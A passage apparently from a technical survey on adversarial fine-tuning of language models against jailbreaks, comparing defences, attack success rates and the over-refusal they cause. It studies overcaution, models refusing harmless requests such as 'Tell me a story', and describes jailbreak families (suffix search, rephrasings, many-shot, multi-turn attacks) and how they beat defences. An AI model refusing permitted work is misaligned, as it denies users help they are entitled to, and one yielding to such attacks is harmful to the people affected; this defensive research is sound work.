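The results for other mixing shares are more convincing. Each column below shows a separately trained pair of models, except at $\alpha=0$, where the methods are identical.

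| Share $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 75% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 65% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 20% | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| Sum | 75% | 22.5% | 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The sum did better than the union at eight of the nine intermediate shares, averaging 14% compared with 38%. The last column isolates the effect of the perturbations, because both models in it were trained only on rephrasings. Adding a ball around each rephrasing cut the at-least-one ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%. The success rate of suffixes fell from 55% to 2.5%, although neither model was trained on suffixes.

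Using perturbed rephrasings in just a tenth of the batches reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 22.5%. The table doesn't identify a best share, because the 5% at $\alpha=0.6$ and the 20% at $\alpha=0.7$ differ by six requests and come from one training run each. The share matters more for the union, which did badly when rephrasings were rare or were the only training prompts. Very high shares can also leave direct requests under-trained. These succeeded 7.5% of the time when the sum used only rephrasings, and never at the default share of 0.5.

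How well the sum works depends on the model. Its at-least-one ASR was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B but 52.5% on Mistral 7B, where suffixes still succeeded on 40% of requests. A larger set also doesn't always protect better against new attacks. For example, one attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 8% of the time after mixed training and never after CAT.

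### Adding suffixes and keeping attacks current

Suffix attacks were the main remaining weakness of mixed training. *MIXAT* therefore added perturbed suffix prompts to 10% of the training samples for Zephyr 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. In 120 tests across the three models, the number in which a suffix attack succeeded fell from 16 to 3, and the number in which at least one attack of any kind succeeded fell from 22 to 11.

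Adding suffixes to the training mix takes several times the compute, and it matters most when attackers can run a search on the model itself, as they can with downloadable weights. In tests on Zephyr and Llama models given mixed training without suffixes, suffixes made for other versions of Zephyr never worked. Suffixes made for each defended model succeeded on 12.5% of requests for Zephyr and 22.5% for Llama. This evidence is encouraging but limited for hosted models, because an attacker could search using the service's answers or make suffixes on a more similar public model.

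Attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating them all once, against the original model, roughly doubled the at-least-one ASR. On Zephyr, nearly all the lost protection was against rephrasings. PAIR's success rate rose from zero to 20%, while GCG's fell slightly. On Llama, every kind of attack became more successful.

The perturbations probably went out of date rather than the natural prompts, since PAP's rephrasings don't depend on the defended model. DAT's results fit this explanation, because Hu and colleagues chose their natural prompts before training and computed new perturbations at each step. A developer may therefore be able to write the natural prompts once and use the computing budget for new perturbations. This is a guess, because no experiment has frozen the prompts and the perturbations separately.

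### The same split in models that score text

If protection depends on how attacks change a text, similar patterns should appear outside chatbots. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using three kinds of model that score texts. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers sort them, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers during training. An attack succeeds if, for instance, it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a bad answer outscore a good one. Nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful, which removes one source of error from the comparison.

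Their attacks include random character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps similar to GCG's, and the insertion of an unrelated sentence. The search for edits and swaps could run for up to 512 steps and usually succeeded, so the number of steps it needed is more informative than its success rate. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises the text's score.

| Model and training | Steps for random edits | Steps for token swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds |
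|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, no extra training | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, random edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Reranker, insertions | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Reranker, combined | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |
| Reward model, no extra training | 98 | 94 | 2.3% |
| Reward model, random edits | 256 | 176 | 1.8% |
| Reward model, insertions | 163 | 142 | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 276 | 272 | 0.03% |

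For the reranker, training on edits more than doubled the number of steps an attacker needed for edits but made inserted sentences slightly more successful. Training on insertions nearly eliminated that attack but made the reranker slightly easier to break with edits and swaps. Training on embedding perturbations helped against edits, but it reduced the success of inserted sentences by no more than three percentage points in any of the three kinds of model.

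Training the reward model on insertions, by contrast, also made it considerably harder to attack with edits and swaps. Training on the same constraint set can thus protect one model against another family of attacks and slightly weaken a different model's defence against it. Developers have to measure these effects on each model because they can't predict them from the set's definition alone.

Combined training used edits, swaps, insertions and embedding perturbations. It protected well against all the attacks in the table, but it wasn't always the best defence against a particular attack. Swap attacks took 178 steps to break a reranker trained only on token swaps, compared with 151 for the combined one. Combined training also helped little against a search that replaces words with others that fit the context. That search still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every kind of model.

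The models in the robustness tests have at most 3 billion parameters, and their training penalises changes in a score instead of teaching refusals. The results support the general pattern but don't show how much protection a chat model would get.

### Training a model to recover

Another approach is to change what the model learns from each attack. The methods above mostly train on fixed answers. A model can learn to open with a refusal under attack and still have no way back once it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues try to fix this with adversarial self-distillation (ASD), in which the model learns from its own behaviour on the plain request. One round works as follows:

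1. Several attacks run against the current model, and the program keeps the prompts that work.
2. The model, as the student, answers a prompt from this pool.
3. A frozen copy, as the teacher, sees the plain request together with the answer the student has written so far. It gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. For Llama, it also has an instruction to refuse.
4. If a judge rates the student's answer as harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.

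If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$, the loss at each position is approximately

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose the student has written the opening of a harmful answer and has a 90% chance of continuing it and a 10% chance of abandoning it. If the teacher's probabilities are 20% and 80%, the loss is about 1.15, and it falls to zero when the two models agree. The loss therefore corrects the student partway through a harmful answer, where a fixed refusal gives no direct guidance.

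Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that if the losses over the rest of an answer add up to $K$ on average, the student's probability of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limits the difference to 0.1 when $K=0.02$, but when $K=2$ the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. The bound also offers no protection if the teacher wouldn't eventually refuse, and the loss used in practice only approximates the one in the proof.

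The table shows success rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Repeated direct request | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% |
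| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% |

These low rates don't show that ASD depends less on the constraint set, because its training pool contained the same attack families as the test (GCG, PAIR, random variations and diffusion prompts), though with different harmful requests. The only test attack outside the pool was the repeated direct request on Qwen, whose success rate fell from 29% to 1%. The Llama result is also somewhat optimistic, because the team reported the round with the lowest at-least-one ASR on these same test requests. Two later rounds gave 14% and 16%.

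Ordinary fine-tuning with the same attack families also reached low rates eventually. In a separate experiment on Llama, the team trained a model on the teacher's fixed answers and collected new attacks after each round. Its at-least-one ASR fell to 51%, then 42%, then 2%, but by the third round it refused almost every safe question. The second round cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 46% to 13% but raised the rate for random variations from 9% to 27%. The third round brought both to zero.

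A fairer test of recovery uses an attack that was missing from the pool. Each model received a plain harmful request with the first few tokens of a harmful answer already written, then continued from there. On Qwen, ASD returned to an explicit refusal more often than DAT at every length tested, while DAT often produced broken text or stopped. On Llama, this advantage disappeared. After eight tokens, ASD and DAT each continued with harmful content 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often (16% versus 6%). Recovery training may therefore make some models less dependent on the choice of training attacks, but success on one of two models isn't enough to justify a narrower constraint set.

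The pool still matters a lot when DAT is combined with ASD. DAT's main weakness on Qwen was PAIR, which produced 130 of the 144 successful attacks in the first pool collected against it. After one round of training on that pool, PAIR's success rate on the test requests fell from 35% to 8%, and after a second round it fell to zero.

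## What each constraint set costs on harmless requests

A model that refuses everything resists every attack, so comparing how well constraint sets protect a model is useful only if we also compare how much each one worsens the model's responses to harmless requests.

### How a model learns to refuse too much

Most worst-case fine-tuning trains the model to refuse every attack prompt. This strengthens the link between refusal and any cue the attack prompts share, even if the cue is unrelated to harm. The model then starts refusing harmless prompts that contain the same cue.

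While chatting with R2D2, the model trained on suffixes, Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a harmful request phrased as a command but complied when the same request was phrased as a polite question. They attribute this to the training data, where most harmful requests are commands that open with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Training varied the suffixes but kept the same command style, so a command reliably indicated that the model should refuse. R2D2 complied with 30% of 40 harmless requests written in this style, compared with 97.5% for a model trained on embedding perturbations (CAT).

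Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful requests set in a novel, all with refusals, and ten harmless ones with ordinary answers. Then 99% of the requests set in novels are refused, so the setting alone is a strong cue to refuse. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless requests set in novels, also with ordinary answers, the share falls to about 50%, and the model can only lower its loss further by using the content of the request.

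A wider constraint set tends to include more attacks that share cues with harmless prompts. Harmless prompts rarely contain gibberish suffixes, but ordinary users often tell stories, mention their jobs or describe sad circumstances, as rephrasing attacks do. Embedding perturbations cover everything close to a harmful request, which may include harmless questions with similar vocabulary. However, a wider set also makes the training prompts more varied. If harmful requests come in 40 styles, a commanding tone no longer predicts refusal. Widening the set can therefore increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on which cues it adds and which it makes less predictive of refusal.

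In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. They compared harmful requests, harmless requests, and look-alikes that sound dangerous but are harmless. Before training, the look-alikes clustered with the harmless requests. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the shift causes refusals, because the plot shows only two dimensions of states that have thousands.

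Safety fine-tuning can increase refusals of harmless requests even without attacks. Yi and colleagues also measured refusals of 130 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. The original Llama model refused 10.0% of them. Fine-tuning on refusals without attacks raised this to 18.6%, and four methods that attack the hidden states raised it to between 26.2% and 44.6%. On Mistral 7B, however, fine-tuning without attacks led to a refusal rate of 49.2%, slightly higher than with either of the two attack-based methods tested.

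### Compliance by training set

*MIXAT* reports how often models comply with XSTest's 250 safe questions after training on different constraint sets.

| Trained on | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 98.8% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Rephrasings (PAP-AT) | 94.0% | 84.4% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 50.8% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
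| Mixed | 74.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Mixed, with some suffixes | 56.4% | 47.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 33.6% | – | – | – |

Training against a wider constraint set does not always make a model comply with fewer harmless requests. The set used in mixed training contains both the rephrasings used in rephrasing training and the perturbations used in CAT. Mixed training leads to lower compliance than rephrasing training on all four models in the table, by 20 to 45 percentage points, and on two further models in the same study. Compared with CAT, however, it leads to higher compliance on Zephyr and Qwen2.5-32B and lower compliance on the other two models in the table.

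Adding suffixes widens the set again. Compliance fell by 17.6 points on Zephyr but rose by 7.6 points on Llama and 6.4 on Qwen2.5-14B. Training against more attacks therefore doesn't always lead to more refusals, but the increases are weak evidence that suffixes make a model more helpful. When the testers repeated mixed training on Zephyr with three random seeds, compliance was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%, while the at-least-one ASR was 12.5% every time. Chance in a single training run could easily produce a difference of 7.6 points, which is 19 questions out of 250, and could also account for much of the fall on Zephyr.

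Other differences in training can also affect compliance:

- **Loss.** R2D2 uses a different loss from the others, and the loss can matter more than the set. *MIXAT* includes two versions of latent adversarial training (LAT) on Zephyr, which differ in how they preserve ordinary behaviour. One complied with 38.4% of XSTest and the other with 93.2%.
- **Steps.** Shortening CAT's schedule on Zephyr to match mixed training's reduced compliance from 50.8% to 45.6%, which is too little to explain the 74.0% for mixed training.
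- **Utility data.** R2D2 and CAT both draw ordinary conversations from a collection called UltraChat, but a method can give them more or less weight. A developer who increases that weight while widening the set may see compliance rise for a reason unrelated to the attacks.

We therefore can't attribute R2D2's 33.6% to suffixes alone. The gap between rephrasings and the sets with embedding perturbations is better supported, because it appears on six models trained with one research team's setup.

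That gap may come mostly from perturbing plain requests, which are short and direct like XSTest's questions. When mixed training on Zephyr used only perturbed rephrasings and no plain requests, compliance was 93.6%, almost the same as the 94.0% for unperturbed rephrasings, and the model was about as robust as one trained on the usual mix. But this was a single run, and using rephrasings for 90% of the mix instead of 100% gave only 53.6% compliance. The experiment is worth repeating several times, because if the result held up, a developer could get most of the protection with little loss of compliance.

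### Scores that hide the cost

Knowledge tests barely detect over-refusal. Zephyr scored 56.2% on MMLU and R2D2, its trained version, scored 56.1%, even though R2D2's compliance on XSTest was 65 points lower. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, and a model that refuses heavily in chat can behave normally without it. ARC, a set of science questions, is even worse at detecting over-refusal because it only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model that would have refused can still score well. *MIXAT* repeated MMLU with the template, and R2D2 scored 47.8% while the original Zephyr scored 55.6%.

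The XSTest results understate how much rephrasing training harms a model's responses to harmless requests, because XSTest measures whether a model answers, not how good its answers are. MT-Bench uses a judge model to score answers to open-ended questions. Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 58.6 out of 100 after rephrasing training, although the model still complied with 84.4% of XSTest prompts. Mixed training lowered the score to 55.6. Qwen2.5-14B scored 85.3 before training, 71.8 after rephrasing training and 62.3 after mixed training.

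XSTest scores from different studies aren't directly comparable either. The original Llama 3 8B had a compliance rate of 98.0% in *MIXAT* but 66.0% in tests by Hu and colleagues, a gap of 32 points. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for this, because the gap varies by model. A publicly released LAT model scored 63.6% in *MIXAT* and 44.4% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, a gap of 19 points, and the gap for mixed training with suffixes was only two points. The teams may have used different settings or different rules for what counts as a refusal.

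Comparisons within the study by Hu and colleagues are more useful. Llama complied with 46.4% of the questions after training with either their method, DAT, or CAT, and with 53.6% after training on DAT's natural prompts without perturbations. The original Qwen2.5-14B complied with 74.8%, compared with 54.4% after CAT and 46.4% after DAT. Adding the natural prompts to CAT made no measurable difference to compliance on Llama but lowered it by eight points on Qwen2.5-14B.

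### Ordinary conversations and the old model's answers

The usual remedy for refusals of harmless requests is the utility part of the loss, which trains the model on ordinary conversations. R2D2 had this data and still refused to tell a story, so the remedy prevents complete collapse, but the model can still refuse harmless requests because of features they share with attacks. Ordinary conversations probably contain too few prompts that resemble attacks.

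This data may also explain some of the drop in MT-Bench scores. Training on UltraChat makes the model imitate UltraChat's answers, which may be worse than what a well-trained chat model would have written. A developer can instead penalise the model for departing from its own earlier behaviour. The penalty is the KL divergence, which for each next token is

$$\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

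where $p_0(v)$ and $p_\theta(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to token $v$. Suppose the original model starts a helpful answer 95% of the time and a refusal 5% of the time. If training changes this to 90% and 10%, the penalty is about 0.02. If it changes it to 50% and 50%, the penalty is about 0.49. Small changes cost little, while a real shift towards refusal costs much more.

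Of the two LAT models above, the one with 93.2% compliance was trained with a KL penalty, and the one with 38.4% was trained on ordinary answers. The KL version scored 62.1 on MT-Bench, slightly above the original Zephyr's 61.4. But at least one attack succeeded against it on 97.5% of requests, compared with 52.5% for the other version, so the KL version's helpfulness came mostly from giving up protection. Its score on ARC's easier questions also fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, so a penalty measured on one kind of prompt may not preserve behaviour on another.

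Hu and colleagues trained DAT, CAT and mixed models with different KL penalty strengths and different numbers of perturbation steps, then plotted robustness against XSTest compliance. DAT was more robust at every level of compliance they compared. Even when it complied nearly as often as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods. However, they measured robustness only against diffusion prompts, the kind DAT trains on. The results are good evidence that developers can tune the trade-off between robustness and compliance, but weaker evidence that DAT offers the best trade-off against other attacks.

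### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A more direct remedy is to train the model to answer harmless prompts that contain the same cues as attacks, such as the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. If the training data includes requests for both love scenes and malware under the same fictional pretext, the pretext is no longer a reason to refuse. The same approach would suit past-tense questions, since training against past-tense attacks also increased refusals of borderline harmless questions.

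A developer who widens $N(x)$ should therefore widen the harmless data to match. For a suffix set, this means adding harmless questions with suffixes attached, and for an embedding set, harmless questions with perturbed embeddings. These examples also train the model directly on questions like how to kill a Python process, which a KL penalty on everyday conversation hardly affects.

Training on such data can also make the test less informative. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a model trained with Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers, complied with 67.2% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than the original Llama model. But the defence's developers had included XSTest in training, so the score suggests that training on look-alikes can prevent refusals of those same prompts and reveals little about new ones. Developers should keep some types of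 harmless prompt out of training so that they can test for cues the training examples missed.

### Adjusting the model after training

Mixed training leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The developer can then turn the effect of training up or down without repeating it:

$$W=W_0+c\,AB.$$

Here $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two small matrices, and $c$ is the scale. Setting $c=0$ restores the original model, and $c=1$ gives the model as trained. *MIXAT* tested scales from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. Attacks succeeded less often as $c$ rose, but above 1 the models began to lose much of their usefulness because they refused too many harmless requests. With mixed training, scales between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility, and the attack success rate fell faster as $c$ rose than it did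 with CAT.

Scaling down the adapter takes little enough compute to try on any model trained this way. But it weakens everything the adapter learned, including the refusals the developer wants, and affects good cues as well as bad ones. Protection against one attack family may disappear sooner than protection against another, so each new scale needs a full set of attack tests.

Yi and colleagues try to correct only the prompts that the model is likely to refuse by mistake. Their method, LATPC, begins with an attack on hidden states. They find the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, then subtract part of it from the states of harmful requests during training. This makes the harmful requests look harmless inside the model, but the model learns to refuse them anyway. This training pushes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones towards the harmful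 group.

The correction happens when somebody uses the model. At each layer, a simple classifier computes a score $z=w\cdot h+b$ from the hidden state $h$, where a high score means that the prompt resembles a look-alike more than a plainly harmless request. If the score is above a threshold $z_0$, the method moves the state the shortest distance that brings it down to the threshold:

$$h'=h-\frac{z-z_0}{\|w\|}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

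With $z=2.9$, $z_0=-4.6$ and $\|w\|=3$, the state moves by 2.5. This lowers the classifier's probability from about 95% to 1%, and the later layers process the prompt more like an ordinary question.

Yi and colleagues tested the trained models with and without this calibration. The attack figures are for Adaptive Attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search.

| Model | Look-alikes refused, without → with calibration | Attack success, without → with calibration |
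|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 36.2% | 67.9% → 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.1% → 45.0% | 10.7% → 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5% → 33.1% | 0% → 0% |

Calibration reduced over-refusal on all three models, but they still refused at least twice as many look-alikes as they did before any training. The exact size of the Llama model's improvement is uncertain because the main results give 26.2% for the calibrated version instead of 36.2%. The classifier's training examples and the test questions both came from OR-Bench, so the benefit could be smaller for look-alikes from another source.

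The Mistral result may arise because the classifier is trained to separate look-alikes from plainly harmless prompts and never sees harmful ones. It may therefore classify a truly harmful request as a look-alike, in which case the correction makes that request seem harmless too. Yi and colleagues instead suggest that Mistral has weaker safety training and is more sensitive to changes in its hidden states. Both explanations could be right, but neither accounts for Llama, where moving prompts towards the harmless group made the attack much less successful. Until that result is explained, a developer should treat calibration as a change to the whole defence and attack the calibrated model directly.

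### Refusals in real traffic

None of these remedies removes the trade-off, so a developer still has to decide how many refusals of harmless requests to accept for each harm prevented. The answer depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The developer can release model X, which fails on 30% of attacks and refuses 1% of harmless requests, or model Y, which fails on 5% and refuses 3%. X gives 30 harmful answers a day and refuses 9,999 harmless requests. Y gives 5 harmful answers and refuses 29,997 harmless requests. Compared with X, Y gives 25 fewer harmful answers a day but refuses 19,998 more harmless requests, or about 800 for each harmful answer prevented.

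If a mistaken refusal delays a user by 20 seconds, because they rephrase the question and get their answer, 800 refusals take up about four and a half hours of people's time. That delay is well worth accepting to prevent usable instructions for a weapon, but not to prevent an insulting poem. If the people refused are asking about an overdose, the delay is a poor measure of the harm, and 800 refusals might do more damage than one harmful answer.

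In general, let $a$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $H$ the cost of a harmful answer and $R$ the cost of a mistaken refusal. Y prevents $0.25a$ harmful answers per request and adds $0.02(1-a)$ refusals, so it is the better model when

$$\frac{H}{R}>0.08\,\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

| Attacks per million requests | Harmful answers prevented | Extra refusals | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
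|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 19,998 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 19,800 | 8 |

Model Y could suit a public chatbot that attackers target constantly but be a bad choice for a company's internal assistant, even if the models and the harm are the same in both cases. Restricting the worst-case search to the most severe harms would also limit the extra refusals to the subjects where they are most useful.

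The calculation treats attacks as separate attempts, but a determined attacker tries again. With 20 independent attempts, someone attacking X would succeed almost every time and someone attacking Y would succeed 64% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of success against Y would rise to 99.4%. Y's extra refusals would then do little more than delay the attacker, unless the service notices repeated attempts and blocks the account.

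XSTest can't supply the 1% and 3% in this example. Its writers chose questions that resemble unsafe ones, while most real requests don't. If look-alikes make up a share $w$ of harmless traffic, the overall refusal rate is

$$w\,r_{\text{look}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

where $r_{\text{look}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the refusal rates on look-alikes and on everything else. Mixed training on Zephyr refused 26% of XSTest. If $r_{\text{other}}$ were 0.1%, that would mean about 0.4% of harmless traffic when $w$ is 1%, and 2.7% when $w$ is 10%. XSTest measures neither $w$ nor $r_{\text{other}}$.

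XSTest may not correctly rank two models by how often they refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, CAT complied with more of XSTest than mixed training did (48.4% versus 40.0%), but with fewer of the 40 simple harmless requests in the style of "Tell me a story" (65% versus 85%). Those 40 requests don't really represent other traffic, since their writers copied the style of harmful commands. If they did, CAT would refuse more harmless requests overall unless over 70% of them were look-alikes, meaning harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Still, a developer who chose between these models on XSTest alone could easily pick the one that refuses more harmless requests in use.

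Developers should measure the refusal rate on a large sample of the service's own harmless requests. In a sample of 250, a model that refuses 1% would refuse only two or three, too few to distinguish it reliably from one that refuses 3%. With 5,000 requests, the expected counts are 50 and 150. Developers should run the sample through the whole product, because a perplexity filter or a separate classifier can refuse requests that the model would answer.

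## Testing the chosen set and revising it

After training, a developer needs to know whether the model resists the attacks in $N(x)$ and whether $N(x)$ contained the right attacks. Because a model can do well on one count and badly on the other, the tests below are ordered to check the two separately. The last column lists the entry of the threat model to reconsider.

| Test | What a bad result usually means | What to change |
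|---|---|---|
| Attacks inside the set, with a larger budget than in training | The training search was too weak, or the list of requests $D_h$ too short | The search or the list; also the budget entry, if attackers can afford the larger budget |
| Attacks just past each limit | The model learned to resist attacks only up to the limit | The entry for length, turns or what the attacker can write, unless the product enforces the limit |
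| A family left out of training | Protection doesn't carry over to that family | What the attacker can write, if anyone can send such prompts |
| Harmless requests in the form of the attacks | The model refuses the form | The harmless training data; the threat model can stay as it is |

A model that fails against attacks inside the chosen set will probably fail against attacks outside it too, so testers can't tell whether the set's limits were wrong. It is better to fix the search for attacks used in training before testing further.

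### Inside the set, with a larger budget

The developer runs the same kind of attack as in training, but for several times as long, and records the success rate at each search length. If the rate levels off, the final rate is a fair estimate of how often this attack can succeed. If the rate is still rising, the developer knows only that a longer search would succeed more often.

Repeated attempts also count towards the budget. In one test, *MIXAT* sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from a Llama 3 8B model with mixed training. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, hardly changed the average attack success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. A tester who samples only one answer per prompt would miss this increase.

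A low success rate may also come from a faulty test. A suffix search optimises a sequence of tokens, but the attacker sends text, and the model may split it into different tokens. Chen and colleagues found that their attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3% when they didn't correct for this. Anyone who missed the mismatch would have credited the defence with the drop. Running the same code on the model from before safety fine-tuning, where the attack ought to work, should catch most such faults.

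### Why the attacks must be adaptive

All of these tests need adaptive attacks, which someone designs or tunes with knowledge of the defence. Training changes which prompts work, so a collection of old prompts mostly measures whether the model has learned to refuse that collection. *MIXAT* shows the size of the effect on 40 requests, by comparing prompts made for the undefended Zephyr 7B with prompts made for each trained version. (These are separate runs, so some figures differ from those given earlier.)

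| Trained on | PAIR, made for the undefended model | PAIR, made for this model | GCG, made for the undefended model | GCG, made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 15% | 55% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Rephrasings (PAP-AT) | 5% | 32.5% | 20% | 47.5% |
| Mixed | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Prompts made for another model are still worth including. TAP prompts made for the undefended model broke R2D2 on 25% of requests, while TAP run on R2D2 itself broke it on only 15%. The difference is only four requests, but a new search can easily miss an existing prompt that works, and an attacker will try both kinds.

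Researchers often test defences on one fixed set of attacks to make the comparison fair. *TERM* (2026), which compares defences on seven attack families, gives every defence the same prompts so that differences in the results come from the defences. However, none of the prompts can then exploit a weakness specific to one defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how much the choice of test attacks matters. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and human testers, choosing the automated method that seemed most promising for each defence and using a lot of computation. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains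 a model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, it reached 100% on HarmBench.

The attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack, such as seeing the detector's confidence score when they attacked the filters. The figures also come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is almost no evidence of how often adaptive attacks will succeed.

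The results' implications for worst-case fine-tuning are less clear. Nasr and colleagues fault the three trained defences they broke for training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They think only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. But one of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, comes close to that by fine-tuning a detector with a min-max objective, and the attackers still got past it in every case. Their prompts redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, a tactic that may never have come up in the training search.

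Another of the 12 defences, MELON, shows roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the model a second time with a different instruction and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. A search with no information about this method succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full information succeeded 95% of the time. So a search can adapt a good deal just by keeping the attempts that work, and developers gain little by hiding the defence's design.

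Automated attacks aren't enough either. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 people took part and a success by any of them counted. But a public chatbot is also exposed to many people, any of whom might break its defences.

### Just past each limit

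The next attacks each break one limit and keep the rest. If training used suffixes of 20 tokens, the test might use 25, 40 and 120. Given what Fu and colleagues found, attack success should rise only slowly as the suffix grows. A sudden jump at 25 tokens would suggest the model had learned something specific to the training length.

The developer should also test the model on prompts far longer than any in training. "Many-shot" attacks, for example, put hundreds of examples of harmful compliance in the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers monitors that read a model's internal activity, treats these attacks as a key change to prepare for.

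To test a fluency limit, evaluators loosen the perplexity threshold in steps. To test a language limit, they translate the harmful requests into the languages that users speak, starting with those that the training limit mostly excluded. They also include past-tense versions of the requests.

A slow rise past a limit means that protection extends beyond it, so the developer can leave the limit alone. After a sharp rise, the developer has to check whether the product enforces the limit. If the service cuts messages off at a certain length, for example, longer attacks can't reach the model. If the limit existed only in the training program, the threat model was wrong and the developer has to expand the set of attacks.

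### Later turns

Most worst-case training uses single prompts, so conversations of two or more turns fall outside the attacks trained against. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, spending at most 30 minutes per attempt, and reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

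On the three defences with open weights, one of them latent adversarial training, human testers had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported no successes for automated attacks. CYGNET had appeared more robust than one of the open defences under automated attack, but it was less robust against the human testers.

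The experiment changed two things at once by using human attackers and allowing them several turns. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but nobody measured how well the same people would have done with only one. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates.

Later work has replaced the human testers with programs, and the problem remains. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and that turns that look harmless alone can combine into an attack. The size of the effect depends heavily on how testers measure it. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under three conditions. The first used each attack's own settings and judge. The second allowed no more than ten messages to the model. The third kept that limit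 and counted only the answers that three judges all called harmful. The table gives success rates on GPT-5, a model from 2025.

| Attack | Own settings and judge | At most ten messages | Ten messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
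| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The attack that looked strongest drops to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower an attack's success rate, so the rates in the last column may be too low. Even so, the best attack there succeeded on a quarter of the requests, and on Llama 3 8B it succeeded on 45.9%. These models had only their makers' safeguards, so the results don't show how much worst-case training on conversations would help.

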